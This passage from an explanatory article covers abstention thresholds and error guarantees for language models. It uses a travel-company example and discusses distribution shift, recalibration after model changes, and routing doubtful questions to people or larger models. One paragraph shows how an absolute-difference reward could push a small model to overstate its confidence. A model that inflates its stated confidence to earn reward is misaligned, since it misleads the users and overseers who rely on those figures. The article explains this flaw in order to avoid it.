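The company therefore requires nine matching answers. The added 1 allows for the next customer's question, which the model might answer wrongly. If that question comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to be any one of the hundred, so the limit holds on average without any assumption about how the model works. The method works with models of any size, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested it on Gemini Pro.

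The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Among the 48 answers actually given, 4 are wrong, or 8.3%. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit this second share instead. They add a safety margin to the observed error rate, and the simpler of their two formulas is

upper limit = wrong / answered + √(ln(1/γ) / (2 × answered))

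where γ is the acceptable chance that the limit is too low. With γ = 5%, the company's 8.3% becomes 26%. If it had seen the same error rate in 4,800 answers, the upper limit would be 10.1%, so a tight guarantee takes a lot of labelled questions.

Dong and Shinnou used semantic entropy over ten samples to measure uncertainty. Llama-3.1-8B answered 93.7% of TriviaQA questions with a 10% error limit and 71.6% with a 5% limit. By their figures, the stricter limit avoids another 5.4 wrong answers per hundred questions but loses 16.7 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. On CommonsenseQA, where the model makes more errors, it answered only 39.1% of questions at the 5% limit. For Vicuna-7B, an older model that gets 41% of those questions wrong, no threshold met the limit in any of 100 trials.

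The limit applies to whatever the grader counts as an error. Dong and Shinnou accepted a TriviaQA answer if it was similar enough to the reference answer. By that standard, Llama was wrong only 11.5% of the time when it did not abstain. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a closely related Llama model, trained to answer and supplied with passages, was wrong 26.5% of the time. The prompts and grading differ, but the similarity test may well count some wrong answers as correct.

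A threshold also helps only if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, so it wouldn't help a model that always states 60%. Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Pause and Reflect* for a system that samples several chains of reasoning and combines their answers by vote. On school arithmetic, a plain majority vote was right 82.3% of the time. Most of the improvement came from giving better-scored chains more weight, which raised accuracy to 87.4%. Abstaining on fewer than 5% of problems then raised accuracy on the rest to 90.1%.

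### When new questions differ

The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Suppose the valley line closes after the travel company sets its threshold, and customers start asking about that route. All ten sampled answers may then name the same train, which no longer runs. If 60 of the next 100 questions pass the threshold and 25 of those answers are wrong, the error rate across all 100 questions is 25% instead of 5%. The software would not detect this, so someone would have to check the answers to find out.

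*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a related guarantee, which covers the factual claims in an answer. The guarantee frequently failed on all three datasets when the threshold came from a different kind of data. Some ways of scoring claims looked robust with one small model but did worse with another.

Changing a model's settings can make the threshold unreliable, even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied the sampling temperature and the numerical precision of the weights in eight small models. Tests that kept the original settings substantially overstated how reliable the systems were after such a change. A company should therefore set the threshold again after updating its model or making it cheaper to run.

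Doing so with fresh questions takes fairly few labelled examples if the target is modest. To limit wrong answers to 5% of all questions, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' rule needs at least 19. With 19 to 38 examples, it allows no wrong answers among them, so the system will probably abstain a lot until the company has collected more.

### Passing doubtful questions on

A system that would otherwise answer "I don't know" can search, ask the user, try a stronger model when the reasoning is hard, or involve a person when a mistake would be serious. Search alone often isn't enough. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward was given five relevant-looking passages for every question and still got half of the Natural Questions benchmark wrong.

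Based on Dong and Shinnou's TriviaQA figures, a system held to the 5% limit would send about 28 of every 100 questions to a human reviewer. The model had already answered roughly 20 of those correctly and 8.5 incorrectly. Another three wrong answers would get past the threshold and not be reviewed. A reviewer who never made a mistake would raise accuracy from 88.5% to 97%, but would spend 70% of the time on answers that needed no correction.

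Sending the same 28 questions to a larger model saves much less money if measuring confidence is expensive. Suppose an answer costs 1 unit from the small model and 20 units from the larger one. Using the larger model for everything costs 20 units per question. If the small model answers once and states a confidence, the combined system costs 1 + 0.28 × 20 = 6.6 units per question. If measuring confidence takes ten samples from the small model, the cost rises to at least 15.6 units, which removes most of the saving.

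*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trains the stated confidence of a small model that works with a large one. It rewards the small model for right answers and for stating a confidence close to the accuracy of a group of sampled answers, measured by the absolute difference. Comparing each confidence with its own answer's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) could reward inaccurate confidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% gives an average difference of 0.40, while stating 60% gives 0.48. A group estimate of 60% removes that incentive to overstate, because stating 60% then gives a difference of zero.

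Confidence is a poor guide for routing some of the questions that most need to be handed off. Wagner's small models were about as confident on questions with a false premise as on sound ones, so a system that routes by confidence alone would let the small model recommend a train on the closed line. A larger model trained on the same old timetables might make the same mistake. To catch it, the system has to check the premise itself, such as by looking up whether the line is running before answering any question about its trains.
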